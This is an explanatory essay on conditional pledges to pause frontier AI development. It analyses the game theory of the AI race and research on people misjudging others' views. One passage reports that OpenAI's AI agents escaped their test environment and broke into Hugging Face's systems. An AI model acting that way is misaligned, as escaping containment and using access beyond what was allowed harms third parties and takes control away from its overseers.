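# Conditional pledges as a way to reveal hidden support for AI restraint

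## What a conditional pledge is and what it might reveal

A conditional pledge is a promise to act only if a stated number or set of others make or keep the same promise. On 11 July 2026, a few hundred people marched through San Francisco to demand one from the heads of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). They walked from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter 2026, *Photos*). According to *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan 2026), they wanted the chief executive of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing the development of frontier models "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same".

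The group behind the march had been asking chief executives this question for most of a year. In September 2025 it asked Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind. According to Stop The AI Race (2026), he later said that he was open to the idea but that international coordination was one of the main bottlenecks. On 21 March 2026 the group put the question to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, and added that independent auditors should check that everyone complied. Amodei had already responded encouragingly at the Davos meeting in January, but accounts differ on how far he went. According to the organisers' notice for the March event, he said he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. According to Stop The AI Race's notice for the next march, he said he would "figure something out" with Hassabis if they were the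 only two in the race.

### Frontier AI, and what it would mean to pause it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Training them takes so much computing hardware that only a few companies, known in the field as labs, manage it. The four biggest are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Meta and companies in China also build such systems, which makes "in the world" the hardest part of the marchers' demand to meet.

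AI restraint means deliberately slowing, limiting or pausing the development of the most capable AI systems. By a pause, the marchers mean that companies would stop developing more powerful models for a time. Existing products would stay on the market. Slowing means continuing development at a lower rate. "Pacing", the word that company leaders took up in 2026, is much closer to slowing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained it as taking enough time to safeguard models and align them (roughly, make them behave as their developers intend), with outside evaluators to confirm that a company has done so. He added that it does not mean halting training. Altman made the same distinction two days later, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman*.

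The distinctions matter when counting supporters. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued in the same paragraph for slowing down. He therefore supports AI restraint but appears to oppose what the marchers wanted him to promise.

### Why nobody wants to stop alone

The main reason company leaders give for not stopping by themselves is that their rivals would carry on. Anthropic made this argument on 4 June 2026 in a post about AI systems that design their own successors (described in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The company wrote that a slowdown would probably be good but "could leave everyone less safe" if it simply let the least cautious developers catch up (quoted on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World,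 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would therefore back a pause only if several well-funded labs near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop on the same terms.

The same reasoning applies between states. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, said that "each company—and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Amodei said that if democracies alone slowed by more than the lead their companies hold over Chinese ones, Chinese projects would pull ahead. President Trump warned that tighter safety rules could hand China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*. The Chinese side called the American appeals a "Cold War tactic", a phrase repeated in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Companies also face financial pressure. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI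 rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, although OpenAI had postponed its own beyond 2026.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote of the labs, "They could just stop." At least one case supports him. In the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported, without waiting for any rival to do the same. But pausing some of the work after an accident sets a company back much less than pausing all of it for a year or two while competitors continue. When company leaders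 say that they cannot stop alone, the charitable reading is that they expect stopping to seriously harm their companies and to improve safety very little.

### Promises that depend on other people

A conditional pledge is meant for people in that position. The condition that brings it into force is called its trigger. The marchers chose a demanding trigger that requires every other major lab in the world to pause, so a single refusal releases everyone. A pledge could also take effect without unanimity, for example once four out of six labs had signed, or once all the labs in two named countries had.

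A trigger can also be worded so that everyone keeps the pledge without anyone pausing, and this flaw is easy to miss. Suppose every chief executive promises to pause once all the others have paused. They keep their word if they all pause, but also if none of them does, because nobody's condition has been met. One remedy is to make the signatures themselves the trigger, so that once the last person signs, the pause begins on an agreed date. Michaël Trazzi, who organised the marches, seems to have had this in mind when he said that "once we have everyone agreeing" on the conditional pause, "we can enforce this" (exchange4media, *'Stop the AI Race'*). In Anthropic's June post, the trigger is action by other developers rather than their signatures. In the passage that Sloan quotes, the company expects that it would slow or temporarily pause if other frontier developers "also did so in a verifiable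 manner", and if systems existed to verify it. Sloan heard the spirit of the marchers' demand in this, but it is a forecast of what Anthropic would do, which promises less than a commitment would.

Several other kinds of statement about AI restraint resemble conditional pledges, and news reports often run them together.

An unconditional promise binds whoever makes it, regardless of what others do. In November 2026, Anthropic promised that for the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future AI more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the promise was so small it left him nearly speechless. It may be small because a company that has to keep its word even while its rivals race ahead has good reason to promise little.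 A conditional pledge can be large without exposing anyone to that risk.

A statement of opinion does not commit anyone to act. More than 300 people marched through London on 28 February 2026 to demand that chief executives publicly support a pause, according to PauseAI (2026), which organised the march with several other groups. An executive could have met that demand by saying that a pause is a good idea, whereas the San Francisco marchers wanted executives to say what their own companies would do, and when.

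Another kind of pledge, the if-then commitment, is triggered by what a model can do. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment describes the general form as a commitment that if an AI model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place and will delay its work if necessary. In the primer's main example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A lab can make and keep such a commitment regardless of what its competitors do. Writers on AI policy sometimes also call this a "conditional pause", which is confusing because a developer who would stop if its model became dangerous has not said whether it would stop if its rivals did. If-then commitments also have their own problems. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk in its safety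 policy. Several outside experts thought that the Hugging Face break-in might have crossed that line, but Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. By the marchers' account, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause over dangerous capabilities in February 2026.

Another option is to pause first and make staying paused conditional on what others do. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, recommends that a lab unilaterally stop its capability research, move the staff to other work, and start again if nobody follows. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants something similar on a larger scale: pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the intention is serious, negotiate hard, and resume slowly if the talks fail. Irving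 disagrees with campaigners for conditional pledges, who tend to assume that theirs is the easier request. He argues that such a pledge commits a company to act someday on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and why, and that companies do not usually act on such evidence. The objection is strongest for triggers like "credibly does the same", where somebody has to judge what counts as credible.

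### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract is an enforceable conditional pledge that releases everyone if too few people join. Crowdfunding sites rely on such contracts. For example, Manifund, a site where people fund charitable projects, lists a proposed website that would argue against racing to build superintelligent AI. Manifund's *The Why Race Project* explains that supporters pledge money now, and that Manifund passes it on if the project reaches its minimum goal and wins approval, and otherwise returns it. Supporters don't risk paying for a half-funded project, and they can't back out as it nears its goal.

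The pledge the marchers asked for lacks most of these features. It has no deadline or deposit, and a chief executive who broke it would lose only some reputation. The auditors in the March version would help establish whether the other companies had really paused, but they could not make anyone pause. Making the pledge a binding contract between American companies might break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei asked Washington for a waiver for this reason. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need one to *begin* work on safety, which is true but leaves open whether the companies could lawfully sign a contract to slow down together.

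### The case for collecting them anyway

Such promises might still be useful because of what people learn from them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saying that it "helps establish common knowledge" that mechanisms for coordination may be needed. *Pacing the Frontier* was not a conditional pledge, but the same reasoning applies to conditional pledges. A leader who signs one reveals that he would hold back if others did, without having to hold back alone. If enough leaders sign, each may learn that the others were already willing.

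Put as an argument, this rests on three premises:

1. Many of the people who make the decisions, in governments, companies and research groups, privately favour AI restraint.
2. They stay silent because they misjudge how many of the others agree with them, or because they are afraid of being alone.
3. Making their support visible would change what they do.

Hidden support is support for restraint that people hold privately but do not express in public. The first two premises together amount to the claim that there is a lot of it. Any of the three premises can be false while the other two are true.

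The first would fail if leaders did not want restraint, or wanted only a mild form of it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers of the July statement, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". In that case, an honest count of pledges to pause would be low, and publishing it would hurt the cause. People can also claim more support than they feel. When the heads of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show that they wanted regulation that suited them.

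The second premise can fail even where support is wide and sincere, because people may already know about that support. The organisers of the march in March called the race reckless and added that "everyone knows it". If so, there is no misjudgement for a pledge to correct. The same problem arises with the events of 12 September, because after that day none of the four could believe he was alone in wanting a slower pace. But each may not have known whether the others would accept a *pause*, on what terms and for how long, so they could still learn something new from a precise pledge.

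As for the third premise, even if leaders learned that all their rivals would like to slow down, they might carry on as before, because the drawbacks of slowing down would be the same.

This last possibility is the starting point of a competing view, which is that when pledges work, they do so by changing incentives. A lab that signs a conditional pledge gives up nothing unless its rivals give up the same, and if inspectors can catch cheats, breaking the agreement stops being profitable. On this view, private opinions matter little. Much of what the labs say they want fits this view better than the first, because labs that merely lacked information about each other's wishes would have less need of inspectors. The experts in Nolan's report said that the companies were looking for someone who could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. In its post, Anthropic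 likewise asks for protection against a bad actor who uses a slowdown to jump ahead in secret.

The view that pledges work through incentives overlaps with the view that they work by revealing support, since learning that others are willing to hold back also changes what a lab can expect to gain by doing the same. But the two views differ on whether a pledge can have any effect before its trigger is met. Suppose that five of six chief executives sign and the sixth refuses. The condition is unmet, so all five are free to race, and if pledges work only through incentives, the signatures have changed nothing. If pledges also work by revealing support, the five have learned something important about one another, and some of them may act on it. This effect depends on the signatures being visible. A trusted third party could keep them secret until the trigger was met without weakening the incentives,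 but they would reveal no support in the meantime. How much the five could do with what they learned depends on whether each would rather hold back when the others do (a stag hunt, in game theory) or would still do better by racing (a prisoner's dilemma).

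## Changing payoffs and changing beliefs

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters which of these two games the labs are playing. Five labs decide at the same time whether to restrain or race. Each lab's payoff is a number that stands for everything its leaders care about, from profit to staying alive. A lab that restrains gets 10 if at least three of the other four also restrain. Otherwise it gets 0, because a lab that slows down nearly alone loses its business and makes nobody safer. A lab that races always gets 6.

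### When information is enough

These payoffs make the game a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. If all five labs hold back, each gets 10 and would lose 4 by switching to racing. If all five race, each gets 6, and a lab that switched to holding back would get nothing. Both outcomes are equilibria because no lab gains by changing course alone, so the labs can get stuck in a race that none of them wants.

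A lab's choice depends on the probability P it assigns to at least three of its four rivals restraining. Restraint is worth 10P on average, and a lab restrains only when P is above 60%. If the lab thinks each rival will restrain with probability p, independently of the others, then P is 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, which passes 60% when p is about 67%. If every lab gives each rival a 50% chance of restraining, P is only 31% and restraint is worth about 3, so all five race even though they would all prefer joint restraint.

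Here information alone can change the outcome, without payments or punishments. If each lab's estimate of the chance that a given rival will show restraint rises from 50% to 70%, P rises to 65% and restraint becomes the better choice. But the information has to change what labs expect their rivals to do. All five labs in the example want joint restraint even while they race, so a lab that learns what its rivals want must also expect them to act on it, which is why common knowledge matters.

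The 60% threshold also depends on the payoffs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, an analysis of a possible race between the United States and China, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that a player needs less confidence as joint restraint becomes more valuable compared with a joint race. If the payoff from joint restraint were 100 in the example, a lab would need to believe that P was at least 6%, or about 27% for each rival.

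### When information changes nothing

In a variant with one payoff changed, a lab that races while at least three others show restraint gets 12, perhaps because it takes the customers they give up.

| A lab's choice | At least three others restrain | Fewer than three others restrain |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 10 | 0 |
| Race (stag hunt) | 6 | 6 |
| Race (prisoner's dilemma) | 12 | 6 |

The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, because racing beats restraint by 12 to 10 if enough others restrain and by 6 to 0 if they don't. As a lab becomes more confident that enough others will restrain, the advantage of racing shrinks from 6 to 2 but never disappears. All five labs still prefer joint restraint to a joint race. An honest secret ballot would show this unanimous support, but publishing the result would not change any lab's choice.

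Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates two problems that economists have long conflated, using the example of a town that needs a dike. People may stay at home because they fear that too few neighbours will come and their work will be wasted, which he calls the assurance problem. They may also stay at home because they expect the dike to be built without them, which is free riding. He then imagines a town where nobody would knowingly free ride, but nobody knows this about their neighbours. If everyone expects the others to stay at home, the town floods. This is the purest case of the problem that conditional pledges might fix by revealing support.

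### What an enforced pledge adds

With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma unchanged, the five labs could be offered an assurance contract that takes effect only if all of them sign. If even one refuses, the contract lapses, every lab races and each gets 6. A lab that refuses therefore always gets 6, while a lab that signs gets 10 if the other four sign and 6 otherwise. Signing cannot leave a lab worse off, so it can sign without forming any opinion of its rivals.

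Once the trigger is met, each lab would still like to cheat, since its payoff is 12 if it races while the others restrain themselves and 10 if it keeps the contract. A penalty above 2 removes the temptation if inspectors catch every violation. If they catch only half, the penalty must exceed 4.

The contract still depends on what labs believe about each other. A signature helps a lab only if everyone else signs too, so a lab that expects a refusal has no reason to sign. Tabarrok found the same flaw in a dike contract that needs every townsperson's signature. Nobody signing is also an equilibrium, and if signing is even slightly burdensome, the expectation that others won't sign becomes self-fulfilling. Suppose that signing lowers a chief executive's payoff by 1, through angry investors or political trouble in Washington. Signing then yields 9 if all four other labs sign and 5 otherwise, so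 a lab signs only if it sees more than a 25% chance that they all will. If the labs choose independently, it must see about a 71% chance that each rival will sign, which is more confidence than the stag hunt required without a contract.

Tabarrok's remedy is the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who signed if too few others do. With a bonus of 2, signing gives a lab 9 if the contract succeeds and 7 if it fails. Both beat the 6 it gets by not signing, so every lab signs whatever it believes about the others, and the organiser never has to pay. The bonus changes only the payoffs. According to Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), such bonuses have since worked in laboratory experiments by Tabarrok and two colleagues. Frontier labs would be a much harder case, because someone would have to fund a bonus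 large enough to matter to them, and a lab that would rather race than see all five restrain would still refuse to sign if its signature would decide the outcome.

### Telling the two accounts apart

Two thought experiments help to show whether a pledge would work by changing beliefs or by changing payoffs.

A non-binding show of hands could be enough in the stag hunt, but probably not in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the five chief executives were each asked to raise a hand if they would restrain their lab provided that three others did the same. In the stag hunt, a lab that meant to race would gain nothing by raising its hand falsely, because its payoff from racing is 6 whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same lab gains 6 by persuading the others to restrain themselves. A raised hand is then cheap talk (a message that carries no penalty and binds no one), and the others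 have good reason to ignore it.

*Would enforcement work if nobody knew anyone else's views?* Suppose each of the five chief executives received the enforced contract in a sealed envelope, with no petition or poll to go by. If all five signed, the contract's terms were enough. If they refused, but signed after somebody published what the others thought, misjudged opinion was the obstacle and enforcement alone could not remove it. Success with sealed envelopes would not prove that the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma unless the show of hands had also failed, because an enforced contract would also work in a stag hunt.

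These tests also change how to interpret the labs' requests for inspectors, which seemed to favour the view that pledges work through incentives. Katzke and Futerman distinguish commitment, which changes a player's payoffs so that cooperating is always best, from verification, which leaves the payoffs alone and lets each side see what the other is doing. In a stag hunt, verification is enough. So a lab that asks for inspectors may only want better information about its rivals' conduct, which a statement of their wishes cannot provide. A request for penalties would be better evidence of a prisoner's dilemma. The experts quoted by Nolan described a third party that holds every company to the same rules, which sounds like a mix of inspection and penalties.

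### Which game the AI race resembles

Most commentators assume the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls their position the "classic" case because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a lab that slows alone risks defeat. Both points are equally true of a stag hunt. The two games differ in what a lab would do if it *knew* that all its rivals had stopped, which the usual complaint about unilateral restraint doesn't address.

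Some writers do address it. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes two of them before disagreeing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control deal would be unstable near superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything), because a side that broke it could gain a permanent lead within months. Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence is not a reassuring precedent, because a country that has held back from building superintelligence has nothing to retaliate with, unlike one that keeps nuclear bombs in reserve. He concluded that holding back is too risky for anyone unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

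The essay replies with a short calculation. If both sides pause, each gets 0. If one builds while the other pauses, the builder wins W with probability 1 − q and suffers a disaster of size D with probability q. Building against a paused rival is therefore worse than pausing whenever q is greater than W/(W + D), which makes the game a stag hunt. Ash's threshold of 50% is right only if disaster is as bad as victory is good. If disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. The harm of losing the race does not appear in the formula, because nobody can lose to a rival who has stopped. Fear of losing explains why neither side will stop first, but it cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

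A reader commenting on the essay raises the good objection that the people in charge have their own W. A leader who expects superintelligence to save him from ageing and death may value a quick win almost as much as he fears a disaster.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find a similar dividing line for two countries, despite the paper's title. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can stand in for human thinking on most tasks. In their model, the country that builds AGI first receives A, the other receives B, and rushing makes both lose c. If rushing alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, its expected gain is a fifth of the difference between A and B. If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game,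 where it is as stable for both to be cautious as for both to rush.

Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that the case for racing, which assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, is self-defeating. A project that promised such an advantage might provoke rivals to attack before it was finished. A system that strong would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and would put enormous power in a few hands at home. They conclude that two informed governments would race only if each expected the other to. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma, which it treats as a central tenet of the pro-racing view. It argues that this view exaggerates the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

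*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by contrast, presents the incentives view in its starkest form. In its model, three companies race despite a 75% chance of catastrophe. They cover the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, whereas a common rule on how much computing power goes to research would extend it to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. The high risk doesn't make them stop, as it might in a stag hunt, because they choose how fast to build rather than whether to build. Each can go slightly faster than the others, improve its odds of winning the market and count only its own share of the extra danger. If a single lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab. But Gan set the strength of the prize incentive so that the model's labs would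 race at the assumed speed. The model therefore shows which payoffs would explain the race, but it can't show that real labs have those payoffs, because labs stuck in the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt would also race.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, presents a model that allows for both positions. In it, two companies can change speed at any time while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced company is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting mutual restraint from a level start is not. If the danger is high, pacing development to the threshold is an equilibrium, but all-out racing is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects of the other, and this is where revealing support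 for restraint would help most. Secrecy makes pacing harder at every level of danger, because a company that can hide its progress until release can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Revealing support for restraint would not expose a hidden model.

All these models give the labs a reason to want joint restraint, but the round-by-round payoffs in one laboratory game give them no such reason. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players get 2 each per round if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both play safe. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and in it a pledge has no hidden support to reveal. Joint safety becomes the better outcome only once the maximum private risk that players build up over the whole race exceeds about 13%. A lab leader who thinks the risk is lower than that may sincerely oppose restraint.

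Much of the dispute is therefore about the size of the danger, and people can move from one game to another as their estimate of it changes. Whether they know where the danger begins also matters. The experiments in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) gave groups a known threshold for catastrophe, and the fear of crossing it made cooperation virtually assured. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied how precisely people knew the threshold. Cooperation succeeded when the uncertainty was small and failed when it was large, with a sharp change between the two. Another experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found that uncertainty harmed cooperation particularly severely when players did not know the odds, although early signals of willingness to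 contribute helped. AI developers are in a similar position to those players, because they disagree about which capabilities would be catastrophic and have no agreed odds. This makes the optimistic reading of the stag hunt harder to rely on.

Repetition works in the other direction. Labs choose their speed repeatedly, and a lab that cheats today can expect the others to race tomorrow. In the five-lab prisoner's dilemma, a lab that cheats gains 2 at once and then loses 4 in every later round, because everybody drops from 10 to 6. One further round is enough to make cheating a net loss, so long as nobody knows which round will be the last. For this reason, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may have payoffs more like a stag hunt. But reaching AGI first might end the game, and if one round of cheating can win the race outright,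 the threat of later retaliation won't deter it.

### When the labs are not alike

The example gives all five labs the same payoffs, but real labs' payoffs surely differ. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web reported. The economist Christian Catalini responded to the statement by asking why China would wait if American labs slowed down, which was in effect asking whether Chinese labs have the same payoffs.

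A lab that is behind may have more reason to race than one that is ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can pause or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner has raced. In their case of a winner-takes-all contest between well-informed rivals, suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning if both make the same choice. By their formulas, the leader would keep to a mutual pause even if a catastrophe were less than a twentieth as bad for it as a safe win is good. The laggard would keep to the pause only if a catastrophe were more than three times as bad as a safe win is good. They call it Subversion when the leader pauses and the laggard races anyway. Since American companies are ahead, the model suggests that China's signature would be harder to get than theirs, and that telling Beijing how many Americans favour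 restraint would not help much.

One such lab can change what all the others do. In the earlier five-lab stag hunt, if every lab thinks each rival is 70% likely to restrain, that is just enough for all of them to restrain. If one lab then announces that it will race regardless, each of the other four needs all three of its remaining rivals to restrain. The chance of that is only 34%, so they all race. They would need to be about 84% sure of each other to keep restraining. If a second lab also commits to racing, no lab can gain from restraint.

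Five labs that are all willing to stop will still race if each sees more than about a one-in-three chance that any given rival is secretly committed to racing. If restraint needed the cooperation of all four others, a 12% chance would be enough. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), a paper by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, shows that under some conditions even a small chance of facing an opponent who always arms makes an arms race certain. A related paper, *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, describes how this happens: players who are not hostile cannot rule out that the other side is hostile, or that the other side thinks *they* are, so each side's fear adds to the other's. But Baliga and Sjöström also found that talk can bring the probability of a race close to zero if committed opponents are rare enough. The players who gain most from talking are the "fairly tough"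 ones, who want to do whatever they expect the other side to do. If most lab leaders are like this, even non-binding statements could matter a great deal.

A pledge can also survive one committed racer if it takes effect at four signatures instead of five. This works well in the stag hunt, where four labs are enough for restraint to be worthwhile. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, it makes each lab want to be the one that refuses, even with perfect enforcement. If exactly three others sign, a lab gains by becoming the fourth, because it gets 10 instead of 6. If all four others sign, it does better by staying out and getting 12. Each lab therefore has to guess how many others also hope to stay out.

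## Pluralistic ignorance, or misjudging how many others agree

In the stag hunt, all five labs raced because each thought its rivals were too unlikely to hold back. Psychologists and economists have studied whether people really make this kind of mistake, mostly on subjects other than AI. They call it pluralistic ignorance, when most members of a group misjudge what most of the others think. It is an error in second-order beliefs, or beliefs about what other people believe or want.

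A lab has pluralistic ignorance if, for example, 80 of its 100 researchers would like to slow down but the typical researcher guesses that only 30 would. All 100 may understand AI perfectly well and still be wrong about their colleagues. If 50 want to slow down, 50 don't, and everybody knows it, the lab has a real disagreement, and publishing a count would teach nobody anything. If 20 want to slow down and correctly guess that they are 20, they aren't misjudging their colleagues either, but from the outside they may look just like the misinformed 80, because both groups keep quiet. To tell them apart, somebody has to ask people what they think and what they think the others think.

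Researchers disagree about how wrong a group must be to count as being in pluralistic ignorance. Under the strict definition in *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020), most people hold an opinion, wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one, and so act against their own view. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) counts any systematic misperception of others' opinions that many people share. Under this looser definition, a group is in pluralistic ignorance if 80% want AI restraint and the average guess is 60%, even though its members know that most of the group wants it.

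For a conditional pledge, misjudging others' support matters only if the estimate and the true figure fall on opposite sides of a threshold. In the stag hunt, each of the five labs would hold back only if it thought every rival was at least about 67% likely to do the same. If the true likelihood were 75% but the labs estimated 60%, they would all keep racing. An estimate of 80% when the truth was 95% would change nothing. People can also overestimate how many others favour AI restraint, in which case an accurate count will discourage them.

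### How groups misread themselves

The simplest cause is that people take silence for agreement. Lütz and Wardil (2024), in *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance*, give the standard example of a difficult lecture after which nobody asks a question, so each confused student thinks he is the only one. They also simulate the process with groups of 20 that form repeatedly, and nobody is acting when each meeting begins. Members then take turns either following their own inclination or copying the others, and some later adopt the view they displayed. If copying is too common, almost nobody acts first, and the wish to act eventually dies out. At lower rates of copying, many people do act, but the next meeting gives them the same false impression because it again begins with nobody acting. A lasting public record might prevent this, although the model doesn't include one.

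Survey evidence from Saudi Arabia fits this account. Bursztyn and colleagues found that many married men there rarely talked with male friends and relatives about whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. These men made very large errors about other men's views, while men who frequently discussed the question made only small ones.

A loud minority can make people misjudge even more how many others agree with them. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) gives the example of Republicans who support childhood vaccines. They are a majority in their party, but opponents dominate the discussion online, and supporters who expect a quarrel take less part in it. Heavy news coverage of a small movement can have a similar effect. Some people go further than staying quiet and publicly state a view they don't hold, which is called preference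 falsification.

People also assume that others resemble them, which is known as projection. By itself, projection should make supporters of a cause overestimate its popularity. Among Americans, Sparkman and colleagues found that very conservative people underestimated national support for climate action by 33 percentage points and very liberal people by 22. Projection can explain why the conservatives' guesses were lower, but not why the liberals also guessed too low. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) describes the usual pattern as projection plus a downward bias. The errors are regular enough that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, older language model, could predict a country's average guess of how many people were willing to pay to within about five points when given the actual share.

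The downward bias may come partly from outdated beliefs about others. In a model by Gavrilets and colleagues, pluralistic ignorance appears even when everybody speaks honestly. People change their minds first, their behaviour follows, and the rest of the group notices only when enough of them have changed. The gap between actual and perceived opinion therefore grows while opinion is changing and closes after it settles. Two surveys of the same group could give opposite answers just because researchers ran them at different stages. Opinion about AI is still changing, so a survey of what people think others believe about it could quickly go out of date.

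Visible protest seems to correct these errors only slightly. In the American states with the most environmental protests per person, people underestimated support for climate action by 25.9 points, compared with 28.3 in the states with the fewest. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to doubt that a few marches will show the public how many people agree.

### How large the errors are

The best-known early evidence comes from surveys in the early 1990s, in which college students tended to say that they were less comfortable with drinking on campus than the average student was. They can't all have been less comfortable than average, so they shared an error that can be detected without an outside measure of their attitudes. They made the same mistake about their friends. Over one semester, the men's attitudes moved towards the norm they had imagined, but the women's didn't. Schroeder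 and Prentice (1998) saw the wider research on student drinking as a sign of social influence, which makes behaviour more uniform over time.

In spring 2021, Sparkman and colleagues asked 6,119 American adults to estimate what percentage of Americans supported each of four climate policies and what percentage were at least somewhat worried about climate change. They compared these guesses with polls from the same year by the same survey company. Their survey and the polls used identical policy descriptions, so a flattering description alone could not have produced the gap between the guesses and the poll results.

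| Opinion | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Carbon tax with other taxes cut | 67% | 37% |
| All electricity from renewables by 2035 | 66% | 40% |
| Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |
| Worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |

Between 79% and 88% of respondents underestimated support, depending on the question. Democrats, Republicans and independents all guessed, on average, that less than half of people were supportive. People were no better at judging support in their own state than in the whole country. Education made little difference. People with a doctorate guessed 27 points too low, and people who had spent 12 years at school without earning a diploma guessed 28 points too low.

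People outside the United States make the same error. In 2021 and 2022, Gallup's interviewers asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. They also asked them to guess how many out of 100 people in their country would do the same. Worldwide, 69% said they were willing, but the average guess was 43%.

People often misjudge others on many subjects. Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers that had measured 434 beliefs about other people, on topics from tax evasion to party politics. More than half of the respondents came within half a standard deviation of the truth for only a fifth of the beliefs. Bursztyn and Yang warn that researchers may publish more readily when they find errors. They also found that people judge their own group more accurately than other groups,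 although most of that evidence compares American Democrats with Republicans. If the same holds in AI, researchers will know their colleagues' views better than those of a rival lab's staff, so a pledge would reveal more to them about support at other labs than at their own.

### Whether the errors are real

Some of these gaps may arise because people who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess towards the middle, so they overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones. If 80% of a group supports something and its members have no idea how many do, their guesses may average 60% even if no one is silent or afraid and there is no loud minority. A researcher who studied only popular causes would then seem to find hidden support for all of them.

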